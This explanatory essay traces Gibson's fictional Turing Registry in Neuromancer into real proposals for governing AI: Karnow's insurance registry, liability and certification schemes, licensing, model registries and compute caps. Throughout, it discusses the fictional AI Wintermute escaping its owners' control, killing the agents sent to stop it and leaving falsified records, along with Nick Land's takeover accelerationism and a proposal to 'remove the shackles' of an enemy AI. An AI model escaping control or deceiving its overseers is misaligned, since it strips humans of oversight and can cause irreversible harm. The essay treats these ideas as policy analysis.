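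LitCharts puts more weight on the officers' fear, and describes an AI gaining its freedom as the scariest thing they can imagine. The guide doesn't call the fear foolish, but a reader could, since people go to work as usual the morning after it happens. On this reading, the police are protecting humanity's position at the top and use talk of demons to hide this motive. They threaten to shoot an unarmed man and intend to erase the Flatline without a hearing.

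The text supports the first reading better, because the novel shows the murders, while most of the evidence that the new mind is harmless is its own assurance. The second reading is right about the agents' conduct, but brutal and high-handed agents can still be correct about Wintermute.

### What a plot can show about a policy

Gibson chose the outcome, so Turing's defeat is no evidence that a real agency would lose. He was writing a burglary story, and a police victory in chapter 13 would have ended it early. For the same reason, the calm ending doesn't refute the argument Michele made on Freeside. Her argument would be no stronger if Gibson had written a last chapter in which the new mind shut down every hospital on Earth.

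The story also follows a single AI that escapes the Registry's control, so readers can't use it to estimate the Registry's success rate. The new mind tells Case that, before it existed, there was nobody to answer the signals from Centauri. This suggests that no AI on Earth had got that far before. Either none had tried, or the Registry had stopped every one that did.

A plot can still show how a failure might come about, and a reader can judge each step without accepting the ending. Some steps here are accidents of the story. If the agents had avoided the bridge or carried their pulse weapon, Case might well have reached Geneva. Other steps come from how Gibson set up his world, in which companies own the AIs, the AIs act in their owners' names, and the police work in buildings full of networked machines. Gibson could have saved Michele by rewriting a page, but to make the company's orders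 distinguishable from Wintermute's, he would have had to change how the company ran its business.

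## The 1990s: a lawyer turns the Turing Registry into an insurance scheme

In *Neuromancer*, nobody can reliably tell a company's orders from those of the AI it owns. Twelve years after the novel came out, the American lawyer Curtis Karnow argued in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) that real courts would soon face a similar difficulty and would be unable to resolve it. He proposed a "Turing Registry" that would certify programs and pay for the damage they did, whoever was to blame. He credits the name to Gibson's novel in footnote 178, which begins "Apostles of the master will recognize the source".

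Karnow was a former federal prosecutor and a partner in a San Francisco law firm, where he specialised in intellectual property and computer law. He first presented a summary of the paper in August 1995 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. He wrote about intelligent agents, by which he meant programs created on one computer that run on others across a network. At the time people used them mainly to search the internet and filter the results. He expected that within a decade they would make decisions in business, transport and power supply that no human had foreseen, and that some of these would do harm.

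Karnow left aside whether a program can think and used "intelligence" to mean roughly an agent's ability to cooperate with other agents and cope with unfamiliar situations. He took his model from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose experimental programs worked by analogy and occasionally gave bizarre answers. Karnow argued that the flexibility that lets a program find a clever solution will also sometimes lead it to make a terrible decision. He called such decisions "pathological" but said they were not bugs, because removing them would also remove the flexibility.

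Testing could not find them all in advance either. He gives the example of a program with only twenty commands, which can run in any order. There are more than ten trillion possible sequences of ten commands, and a tester who tried one per second would need about 300,000 years to get through them.

### Why a court could not name the cause

Tort law, which lets victims claim damages for civil wrongs, deals with causes in two steps. A court first looks for a *cause in fact*, usually something without which the harm would not have happened. Every accident has many of these, so the court then picks out a *proximate cause*, the one the law holds responsible. It does this largely by asking whether a reasonable person should have foreseen the harm.

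Karnow illustrates the choice with a match that burns down a factory. Normally people would blame the match and whoever lit it. But suppose the factory has tested billions of matches in a fireproof room full of inert gas, and one day oxygen leaks in. The match still started the fire, but most people would now blame the leak. If something wholly unexpected, such as a freak storm, comes between a person's act and the harm, a court may call it a *superseding cause* and excuse the person.

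To show how this method might break down, he invented Alef, an air-traffic control system that directs planes through its section of the sky and can take control of one in an emergency. Alef is a constantly changing collection of agents that run on aircraft, on airport vehicles, in control towers and in satellites. Manufacturers wrote some of the agents, pilots and controllers wrote others, and Alef's own agents wrote still others. No central program makes the decisions.

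Most of Alef's imagined failures look like poor judgement. Collision warnings go off long before a collision is likely, so Alef might learn to discount them and send planes too close to obstacles. It might mistake a plane's sudden drop for a sign of fuel trouble when the pilot has just avoided another aircraft. It might take electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. Its agents might also compete for memory, so that Alef briefly loses contact with a plane at a critical moment.

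If a plane then crashed, the victims' families could sue the radar manufacturer, the controllers or a pilot whose program supplied some of the data. All of them would have contributed, but Karnow argues that none could have foreseen this particular combination, and that a court should treat Alef's decision as a superseding cause, like unexpected fog. Suing Alef would achieve nothing, because a program can't defend itself in court or pay damages, and the group of agents that made the decision may no longer exist. Strict liability spares victims from having to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the defendant caused the harm.

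This argument is weaker than it looks. Karnow himself explains that liability depends on whether people should have foreseen the type of harm, and a collision is a foreseeable result of a faulty air-traffic system. A court could reasonably blame whoever put Alef in charge of the planes. One of his real examples is from 1995, when a disk-controller chip was corrupting data on some computers that ran IBM's OS/2 operating system. He says no reasonable person would have predicted this. But according to his own footnote, the flaw had come to light in 1994 and the latest version of OS/2 disabled a software patch for it, so IBM could arguably have checked. The argument works better for agents that meet by chance on an open network, where no organisation chose the combination.

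### How the registry would work

Karnow's solution relies on the way insurers deal with uncertainty. A life insurer doesn't know when a particular customer will die, but it can estimate how many will die in a year. Karnow thought the risks of using agents were predictable in the same way, even if nobody could predict a particular failure.

A developer would start by submitting an agent to the Registry. Karnow's example is a program that learns its owner's travel habits and makes bookings with the agents of airlines and hotels. The Registry would ask:

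- How likely is it to interact with agents outside the travel business?
- Does it contain a virus?
- How well does it respond to remote instructions?
- How quickly does it cancel itself after it enters another network?
- How much human supervision does it need, and what can it decide alone?

The answers would determine the premium. Karnow writes that "high intelligence correlates with high risk," so the premium would rise with the agent's creativity and the range of situations it could handle.

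Once the developer had paid, the Registry would insert a unique encrypted warranty into the agent, which other computers could check much as they check a digital signature. Airlines and hotels would admit only certified agents. The lawyer called the scheme "self-policing" because it needed no law forcing developers to register, since an uncertified agent would have hardly anyone to deal with. He knew the technology well, as one of his clients was Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP.

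Eventually a certified agent would do something strange. It might block out five floors of a hotel at Christmas as a precaution, or re-route aircraft to suit its owner's trip. The Registry would check that one of its agents was a cause in fact of the damage and then pay, without asking whether anyone had been careless or which agent was most to blame. Ordinary insurers can't avoid these questions as easily. Even an "all risks" policy usually has exclusions, for example for deliberate harm, and a dispute over an exclusion can force a court to look for the proximate cause.

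### Two agents and some invented premiums

Karnow gives no prices, so all the figures in this table are invented. In this example, the Registry charges the expected yearly payout plus 20 per cent for its own costs.

| Agent | Chance of a claim each year | Average payout | Expected yearly payout | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel program that deals only with airlines and hotels | 1 in 200 | $20,000 | $100 | $120 |
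| The same program, able to deal with any agent | 1 in 50 | $60,000 | $1,200 | $1,440 |
| Power-grid agent | 1 in 500 | $50 million | $100,000 | $120,000 |

The two travel programs show how a price can limit a program's intelligence without a ban. The more versatile one costs the developer another $1,320 a year. The developer will probably add the extra abilities if customers will pay more than that for them, and will otherwise keep the program simple.

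The premium for the power-grid agent is a thousand times that for the simple travel program, although the power-grid agent goes wrong less often. It could also be the less intelligent of the two, since most of the difference in premium comes from what it is connected to. Karnow tends to merge intelligence and access. He says that premiums would be high for agents that can interact with power grids or nuclear plants, but then sums up the basis of the premium as the agent's intelligence. A real insurer would have to consider both, and might charge very little for a brilliant agent with no access to anything important.

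An average payout also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. Suppose the power-grid agent's only risk were a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a $5 billion blackout. The expected payout would still be $100,000, and the premium would not change. But if the Registry insured a thousand such agents, it would collect $120 million a year, and one blackout would use up more than forty years of premiums. Karnow suggests that registries might limit what they pay per agent, per site or per event. That would protect the fund, but victims would bear any loss above the limit.

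### Jell-O on the wall

Karnow acknowledges several of the scheme's limits. He expects lawsuits over what the Registry covers. A company might sue if the Registry refused to pay, and a programmer might allege an illegal restraint of trade if it rejected their agent. He regards most of these as ordinary contract disputes, which courts can settle without tracing the causes of an accident through many agents.

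People outside the system present a harder problem. A household that loses power because of Alef, or has planes flying too low overhead, never chose to admit certified agents. He answers that more and more of the world's infrastructure will join the network. If Alef took over the power supply, it would probably act through a computer that had accepted it as a certified agent, and the Registry could then pay for the damage. This might help the household without power, but it does not help people kept awake by aircraft.

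Before certifying an agent, the Registry must also estimate how likely it is to behave dangerously over the long run, though it doesn't need to predict each failure. Karnow calls this "a technical question beyond the scope of this article". That leaves a large gap, because the premium depends on the estimate and a new kind of agent has no record to base it on, whereas life insurers have records of millions of deaths.

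After certification, an agent could rewrite itself or send parts of itself to other computers. Karnow compares keeping a certificate on such a program to nailing Jell-O to the wall, so he would check the messages that programs exchange instead. The Registry would certify only programs that put an encrypted tag on every message, and receiving computers would reject anything untagged. They could do this without determining where one agent ended and another began. But a valid tag would show only that a message came from an approved source. A developer could still be paying the old premium for an agent that had become far more capable since its examination.

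Karnow opposes relying heavily on what he calls "global controls", such as rules forbidding Alef ever to bring planes closer together than a set distance or to interfere with the electricity supply. People usually learn which rules they need only after something has gone wrong, and they use a system like Alef because it can handle situations they haven't anticipated. Fixed rules, he writes, substitute human judgement "formed in advance and so without the key facts". Disconnecting the system from the network would also defeat its purpose. He expects people to accept the accidents that result from using such systems, much as they accept some 29,000 highway deaths a year.

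He admits that controls are a matter of degree, and his own example, Alef, needs at least one. Alef's rules of thumb about the distance between aircraft supplement the federally required minimum. That minimum is a global control, and Alef would be more dangerous without it and hardly less useful.

### A price in place of a ceiling

Karnow's Registry lets an AI become as intelligent as its developer can afford to insure, whereas Gibson's sets a limit. Karnow also replaces the police with ordinary businesses, which protect themselves by refusing to deal with uncertified agents. His scheme has no equivalent of the gun wired to every AI's forehead, though the question about how quickly an agent cancels itself reflects a similar concern. His Registry exists mainly to compensate victims, which Gibson's never does.

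The scheme would have been little use against Wintermute. Tessier-Ashpool could have paid almost any premium, and Wintermute's messages would have carried the company's valid tags. After the Turing agents died, the Registry could have compensated their families without working out whether the order came from the company or its AI, but Wintermute would still have merged with Neuromancer.

Whether to charge higher premiums for more intelligent systems or cap their intelligence depends mostly on the kind of harm people expect. Premiums suit accidents that happen often enough to estimate and are small enough for a fund to cover. They let each developer decide whether a new ability is worth the extra money, and the insurer can raise a premium that turns out to be too low. A cap is cruder and may rule out useful, harmless systems. But it is the better choice if a single failure could be ruinous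 and irreversible, because the damage would be done before a claim showed that the premium was too low. Michele fears this kind of harm to her species, and no fund could compensate for it.

A premium that rises with intelligence requires a way to measure intelligence, just as a cap does. Pricing can work with a rougher scale, because a small error only slightly changes what someone pays, whereas under a cap it may determine whether a system is legal.

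### Later proposals for liability and certification

Other legal writers had more confidence in the courts than Karnow did. Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, warned designers that agents could make them legally liable and argued that well-informed designers could reduce the risk. Their advice assumes that a court can find somebody responsible, which Karnow thought would often be impossible.

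Another approach was to make the agent a legal person, as the law already does with companies. Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) was an important early paper on the idea. Karnow had outlined a legal status for "electronic personalities" in 1994, but he thought it would not help with groups of agents, because a court still could not tell which of them had caused the harm.

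Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, reviewed nearly two decades of this literature. They doubted that Karnow's Registry could identify an agent that kept changing and was spread across a network with no stable boundary. This is a fair objection to a certificate inside the agent, but they didn't discuss Karnow's proposal to tag messages instead. They also mentioned the option of banning such agents altogether as a precaution until researchers know more about the possible harm.

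The review also describes a rival kind of register. In 1996 the legal scholars Allen and Widdison suggested that companies could list their trading agents publicly, stating what each agent was competent to do and the limit on its liability. Wettig and Zehendner later adapted the idea to German law and called the result a "Ltd. Agent", by analogy with a limited company. Customers could check the register to see whether an agent could pay its debts, and the owner of an unregistered agent would be liable for everything it did. Although it would not limit a machine's intelligence, this register is closer to Gibson's than Karnow's scheme is, because it would give a particular machine a public entry and a limited legal status, rather like Wintermute's Swiss citizenship.

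Koops and colleagues recommended stretching existing law in the short term, limited personhood with strict liability in the medium term, and full personhood only in the long term. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), Karnow still thought that negligence and strict liability would probably not be enough to hold companies liable for the autonomous robots they sold or used.

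Another practising lawyer proposed the most detailed of these certification plans. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would set up an American agency to certify AI systems as safe. Developers would test their systems in closed environments, then give the agency the complete source code and the test results, and its staff would run their own tests. The agency could approve a system for some uses and not others, but it could not ban uncertified systems.

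Certification would instead change how courts assigned liability. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The developers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. That company could then sue the others for their shares. If every company behind a certified system were insolvent, a successful plaintiff could claim from a fund run by the agency.

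Scherer shares some of Karnow's worries about foreseeability. A system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways its designers couldn't predict, and a court might treat what it has learned as a superseding cause. But he presents this as a choice for courts, and observes that designers often want their systems to find unexpected solutions, even if they don't want the particular one that causes harm. His rule for uncertified systems also avoids much of the dispute over causation, since victims can recover all their damages before the companies argue over each one's share.

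Systems that change after certification are also a problem for his scheme. He expects frequent disputes over whether the AI that did the damage was still the version the agency had certified, and he would have a court hold a hearing to determine when it stopped being that version. Companies responsible for the AI before that point would keep their protection, and those responsible after it would face strict liability. This should work when a retailer has altered a product, but it is harder to see where the court would draw the line if the product had changed gradually through its own learning.

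Scherer chose liability over a ban because he feared that an agency with the power to prohibit systems would stifle innovation. He also thought AI research would be hard to regulate in advance, since it may need little physical infrastructure and a project's contributors can be scattered around the world. One alternative he lists is compulsory insurance from approved companies, which is similar to Karnow's idea. Another is a system like American drug approval, under which nobody could sell an AI without an agency's permission. He thought this stricter approach might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. That would mean giving up on pricing the risk at about the scale of the invented blackout, which bankrupts the fund.

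### Nick Land and the losing police

The British philosopher Nick Land thought human institutions couldn't manage intelligent machines, while all these lawyers assumed they somehow could. Land taught at the University of Warwick and gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a conference there in spring 1994, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). d'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* names *Neuromancer* among the obsessions of Land's circle. Its members believed that cybernetic technology was developing at an unstoppable pace and that people should embrace the change, a position now known as accelerationism.

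Gibson's police appear in Land's work as "Turing cops". The *Editors' Introduction* (2015) to his collected writings summarizes his imagined world, in which they chase rogue AIs into "labyrinthine crypts". The introduction doesn't report whether they catch any, but Land's wider view gives them little chance. Spike Art Magazine quotes his claim that the accelerating interaction of technology and the economy "crumbles social order in auto-sophisticating machine runaway". An auto-sophisticating machine makes itself more sophisticated, which Gibson's Registry forbids. If the whole economy is driving this process, the Turing cops can't stop it by wiping one mainframe, and can at best delay humanity's defeat.

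Land and Michele agree about the danger but draw opposite conclusions from it. She thinks the threat to her species is a reason to police AIs. The 2026 profile says Land believes that digital superintelligence will kill everyone, and that some of his followers in San Francisco want to bring about an AI takeover as fast as possible. *Neuromancer* supports him only in part, because the police lose but Wintermute needs human help to beat them. His claim is also very hard to disprove, because he could dismiss any success by the police as a delay.

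Karnow sounds a little like Land when he warns against laws that try "to control the uncontrollable". But he worried that such laws would frighten developers away from a useful technology, and he still expected people to be in charge of it, with an insurance fund to pay for accidents.

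## 2023 to 2025: licensing becomes a policy proposal and commentators reach for Gibson

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new law and a government agency, neither of which Karnow's registry had needed. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT about six months earlier, and a Judiciary subcommittee wanted to know how the government could control AI. Altman said he would start with an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke licences and enforce safety standards. PBS (2023) reported that he would accept either an American or a global body.

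In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham reaches the same idea by comparing AI with nuclear power. He says nobody can simply decide to build a reactor, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how people build them and issues the licences. When he asks whether AI tools should need a licence too, Altman replies, "We've been calling for this." But Christina Montgomery of IBM doesn't think the country needs a new agency. She would "potentially" license some tools, and wants the law to define the risks first.

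Graham also warned that no scheme would work if it ignored China. Altman answered that some controls had to have global effect, but that a world organisation might not be necessary. Gibson's agents get their global reach from treaties. Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and thought the United States could set standards for other countries because of its power over AI companies and the supply of advanced chips. He wanted companies above a threshold to need permission, rather than a cap on capability, so the agency could create a ceiling only by refusing every application beyond some level.

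Altman's support for regulation had limits. Eight days after the hearing, he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of its rules (Zhang, 2024, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*). Back in the Senate in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

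Zhang opposes licensing chatbots. He argues that competition among them and with older sources of information corrects many of their faults, and that licensing would weaken this competition. He prefers transparency rules and audits. His argument is reasonable for the harms he considers, such as bias and false information, since a reader can check one source against another. But competition doesn't help with an AI that escapes its owner's control, because a rival product can't restore that control.

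### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Under *approval regulation*, a company must show that a product is safe before the government lets the company go ahead. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider how this might work for AI at three points: before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights, or lets customers use it over the internet. They take their examples from three American agencies.

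The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. An AI regulator could approve a model before anyone distributed it. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials to monitoring after it goes on sale, so the regulator and the company are in contact long before there is a product. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor, another licence to run it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, Mark and Scher suggest air-gapping (keeping a computer off outside networks) and barriers that stop anyone from copying a model out. Of the proposed measures, these most closely resemble Wintermute's shackles, although they restrain the model from outside and don't limit what it can know.

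Approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the developer. Gibson's agents had to notice seven odd patents and work backwards from them, whereas a drug regulator can wait for the company to bring its evidence. If a developer never applies, the regulator loses this advantage and has to look for indirect evidence, as Gibson's agents did.

### A register without a licence

Other proposals were much more modest. In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a plan under which developers of large models would have to register them, and it would be illegal for companies, individuals or government bodies to use an unregistered one. Officials would learn from the register who was working on these models and who was responsible for their use, and the government would gain a small staff who understood the technology.

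*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar scheme in detail. Developers would report a frontier model to a national registry before releasing it publicly. The entry would include the model's size, the computation and data used in training, the results of any safety tests, and the security around its key components. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. The registration threshold would exclude models already in use in September 2024 but include the next generation.

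The registry would have no power to refuse a model, because McKernon and colleagues rule out licensing requirements and mandatory standards. They see registration as the step that makes other laws enforceable. For instance, a company would have to name an agent to receive legal papers when it registers, so people would know whom to sue. A developer that failed to register would be fined either a daily sum or a percentage of its annual turnover.

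Customers would do most of the enforcing, because businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was on the register, much as American employers check that their staff may legally work. The obvious targets are makers of phones, search engines and other software, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste the government's time. To make checking easy, the registry would publish a searchable list with a unique identifier for each model, and developers could display a digital certificate. These certificates resemble Karnow's warranties, except that the law would require businesses to ask for them.

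Wintermute might not have been on the registry, because McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, and Tessier-Ashpool kept its AI for its own use. Under their proposal, a company could likewise run a very capable model in-house without registering it. Approval regulation would cover this case if it applied to training, but developers would then need official permission to train models they might never release.

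| Proposal | Who must register or apply | What happens without registration or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency | Anyone developing AI above a set level of capability | The work has no licence and can't lawfully go ahead |
| Approval regulation, as Mark and Scher describe it | Developers, before training a model, publishing its weights or offering access | The developer may not take that step |
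| Carnegie Endowment registry | Developers of large models | Nobody may use the model |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | Developers of new frontier models, before public release | The developer pays a fine, and businesses may not use the model |

Governments took up only parts of this. Gillian Hadfield, one of McKernon's co-authors, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that President Biden's executive order on AI had partially adopted the registry idea, according to openparliament.ca. She said the registry was meant for the largest models, those capable of general intelligence and of acting autonomously in the economy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

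### What the US Constitution would allow

Mark and Scher mainly ask whether American courts would let such rules stand. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, and some software counts as speech. Their leading example is a case about Snuffle, an encryption program. Federal law treated encryption software as a munition, so Snuffle's author, Bernstein, needed a licence to share it with foreigners. He argued that this kept him from teaching and publishing his own work, and in 1996 a district court ruled that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to say the same of object code, the version that only a machine reads.

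Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI models. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. A model's weights are instructions to a machine, like object code, and probably have no protection. There can be trillions of them, and nobody discusses them one by one. An opponent could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so no court can separate its functional parts from its expressive ones. Mark and Scher think a court would reject this argument, but the Bernstein case ended before the Supreme Court could rule, and the question remains open.

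Much also depends on how a law restricts speech. A *prior restraint* stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that an outright ban on publication is unconstitutional and allow one only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more tolerant of a licensing procedure that gives applicants legal safeguards. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to uphold rules on releasing models. They are less sure about a law that would let the government classify AI research as secret, as it does with nuclear weapons research.

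The charge against Case, "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence", could cover both training a forbidden model and publishing a better training method, since each would help make an AI more intelligent. According to Mark and Scher's analysis, the United States could probably stop the training by requiring a licence, but to block publication it would have to persuade a court that the paper itself was an immediate danger.

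They doubt that the model itself would have any speech rights. The Supreme Court protects corporations' political speech partly because corporations are associations of citizens, which a language model isn't. But what a person writes with a model's help would probably count as that person's speech.

The most serious obstacles to approval regulation are administrative. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. A president could not simply tell an existing agency to start licensing AI, so Congress would have to pass a law. Even then, the usual rulemaking process may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast. The law would also have to say when a developer becomes entitled to an approval, since people can challenge the government for taking away an entitlement without a fair process.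 Roland boasts that his arm of the Registry creates flexibility where it is needed, but an American agency would have to get most of its flexibility from Congress in advance.

### Writers who brought in the Turing Police

Senators and policy researchers usually compared AI with nuclear reactors, aircraft and drugs, and could debate licensing without Gibson. Serious uses of the Turing Police from these years are hard to find. The ones described here come from bloggers, a technology journalist and a consultant who had worked for defence companies. Mark Pesce's essay *Turing Police* did not appear until 2026.

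Two weeks after Altman's testimony, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. The same day, *Ahead of the Curve* (2023), a blog post, compared the statement with the Flatline's speech about the shotgun wired to every AI's forehead, and the blogger wondered about seeing "real-life Turing cops in my lifetime". In this passing allusion, the blogger noticed that people in 1984 and 2023 had feared something similar, but didn't say what anyone should do. The statement doesn't propose a police force either. It names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks, and governments handle those in very different ways.

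Steve Ranger used the novel as a warning in ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws*. The article is undated, but it says *Neuromancer* will turn 40 "in a few months", which places it in the first half of 2024. Ranger, who had once interviewed Gibson, thinks the novelist was right that AI and the laws governing it would become one of the biggest issues for any society. He welcomes the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, but notes that it applies only in the EU and makes exceptions for the police and the military. He also thinks real Turing police would have a much harder job than Gibson's because an AI has no single point to target.

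Ranger was more worried about jobs than about escaping machines. He thought human-level AI was years, probably decades, away. In the meantime, he wrote, automation might affect up to a third of jobs, and middle managers cutting costs could do as much damage as "any brilliant plot from a malevolent AI". So his reading of the novel focuses less on Wintermute than on Case and the others who help it, whom he sees as people who will develop a technology whatever it might do to everyone else.

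He doubted that "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence" would ever be a crime. So far he has been right, or nearly so. According to Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, no country has a law specifically about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, though politicians have made proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. In September 2026, Britain's AI minister claimed that his country had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build one and because copyright law stood in the way. He saw no need for a special bill.

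But Ranger's prediction is less certain than it sounds. If a legislature made it a crime to train a powerful model without a licence, two people who planned to do so could face a charge very like Case's, though under a different name.

An unsigned, undated blog essay, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("Who will guard the guards themselves?"), comes closer to treating the Turing Police as a precedent. It mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from late 2022 or later. It discusses a global task force named after Gibson's and asks who would monitor it. The force would need staff and technology to watch AIs constantly, procedures for handling abuses of power, and protection against cyber attack. Somebody would also have to decide how much autonomy an AI should have.

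The essayist never says who should do the monitoring, though they could have used the novel to sharpen the question. No superior restrains Gibson's agents, and anyone who audited them after the merger would read falsified records.

The most ambitious use is in *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?*, an opinion piece Roberts wrote for an Australian defence website in mid-2024. A few weeks earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he predicted that AI would soon overtake people and that the first country to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. Roberts accepts this for the sake of argument. He also accepts Aschenbrenner's view that a democracy that stopped its own research would hand the lead to China or Russia, so he looks for ways to counter a hostile AI. His suggestions include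 sanctions, cyber operations, and covert teams to attack data centres and the power plants that supply them.

Roberts says the Turing Police make sure that no AI becomes self-aware, but Gibson's agents never mention self-awareness. They object to an AI growing and freeing itself. A larger difference is that Gibson's agents enforce treaties, and in principle would arrest a Swiss, French or American conspirator alike. Roberts wants Australia and its allies to be able to destroy an enemy's AI, perhaps while they develop one themselves. Other countries would have good reason to see this military capability as a threat rather than as law enforcement.

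He suggests that the best way to disrupt an enemy's AI might be "to remove its shackles" and let it act without hostile control. Case does almost exactly this to Wintermute, and the Turing Police arrest him for it.

### What a novel can contribute

In policy debates, a *precedent* is usually an earlier institution with a record that people can examine. Mark and Scher recall that the American aviation agency was created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The agency let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft, and investigators of later crashes found shortcomings in that process. McKernon and colleagues cite this as one reason for governments to run an AI registry themselves. Gibson's Registry has no such record, because he decided how every case would end.

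Chesterman similarly writes that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, like the Turing Test, are "more of a cultural touchstone than serious scientific proposal". The laws assume that the problem is a robot with a body and human-level intelligence, which leaves out most real AI. They also assume that a few dozen words can capture ethics in a form that a machine could interpret, which he thinks misunderstands both ethics and law. Even so, he mentions a 2007 report that South Korea had considered basing a charter of robot ethics on Asimov's laws.

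These objections apply less to Gibson's Registry. Wintermute has no robot body, and nobody expects it to interpret a moral code. The Registry has files, officers and powers of arrest, so people can compare it with real agencies, which they can't do with Asimov's Three Laws. Chesterman's verdict still fits because Gibson leaves out what a drafter would need most: a test of intelligence, a procedure for appeals, and an account of how governments came to sign the treaties.

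Roberts makes a bolder claim for fiction: "Science fiction has a tendency to become science fact." He cites Jules Verne and the killer drones of *Terminator 2* but ignores the predictions that failed. Ranger notes that Gibson imagined a future without mobile phones, and a reader in 1984 could not have known which of the book's guesses would come true.

Fiction is more useful for illustrating a problem than for solving it. *Turing's Red Flag* (2015) describes films in which people mistake a machine for a human being, including *Metropolis* and *Ex Machina*, and raises the question of what would happen if an AI impersonated somebody we trust. It then proposes that an autonomous system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The films make the danger easy to picture, but a legislator could debate the rule without seeing them.

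*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of AI systems that police other AI agents under some form of transnational oversight. The paper supports this idea with two precedents whose results can be checked. Automated programs have long caught malicious software faster than people could, and countries already cooperate against cybercrime.

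## What a cap on machine intelligence would have to measure

Gibson never explains how the Turing Registry measures intelligence, but a real legislature would have to name something an inspector could check. It could cap the computation used to train a model, or the model's scores on ability tests, and either would be a version of the ceiling Case describes to Molly. Or it could set no ceiling and instead forbid AIs to improve themselves, which is the trigger for enforcement that the Flatline describes.

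### A fixed limit on computation

Computation is the easiest of these to count. A developer can estimate the total before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the number of chips and the hours they run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training computation passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A law that capped training at that figure would immediately constrain developers, because the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

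A fixed compute cap would also weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. The research institute Epoch AI tracks this trend in *AI software progress*. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, then two years after the law passed, a developer who spent the permitted 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would get a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it falls to a sixth each year, the permitted run would be equivalent to 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To keep capability where it was, the legislature would have to lower the cap by a factor of 9 in the first case and 36 in the second.

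| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is worth after two years, at the original efficiency | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10 times | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

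Every rate in the table falls within a published estimate, and the low rates are supported by the longest record. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and put the gain at about 3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the gain from prices. It found that the price of getting a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Counting only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware left a gain of about 3 times a year. This measures the cost of running a model, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, compares this result with two others, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,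 and puts all three between 3 and 4.

The high estimates come from recent models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It draws a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that did the most with the least training computation, and estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that somebody else has already reached. This is the right thing to measure for a cap, since the worry is how soon a small, lawful training run will match a large, forbidden one. But the result is sensitive to which models lie on the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made direct comparisons of this kind, got results from 2 to 400 times a year with a median of about 10, and called the method quite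 unreliable.

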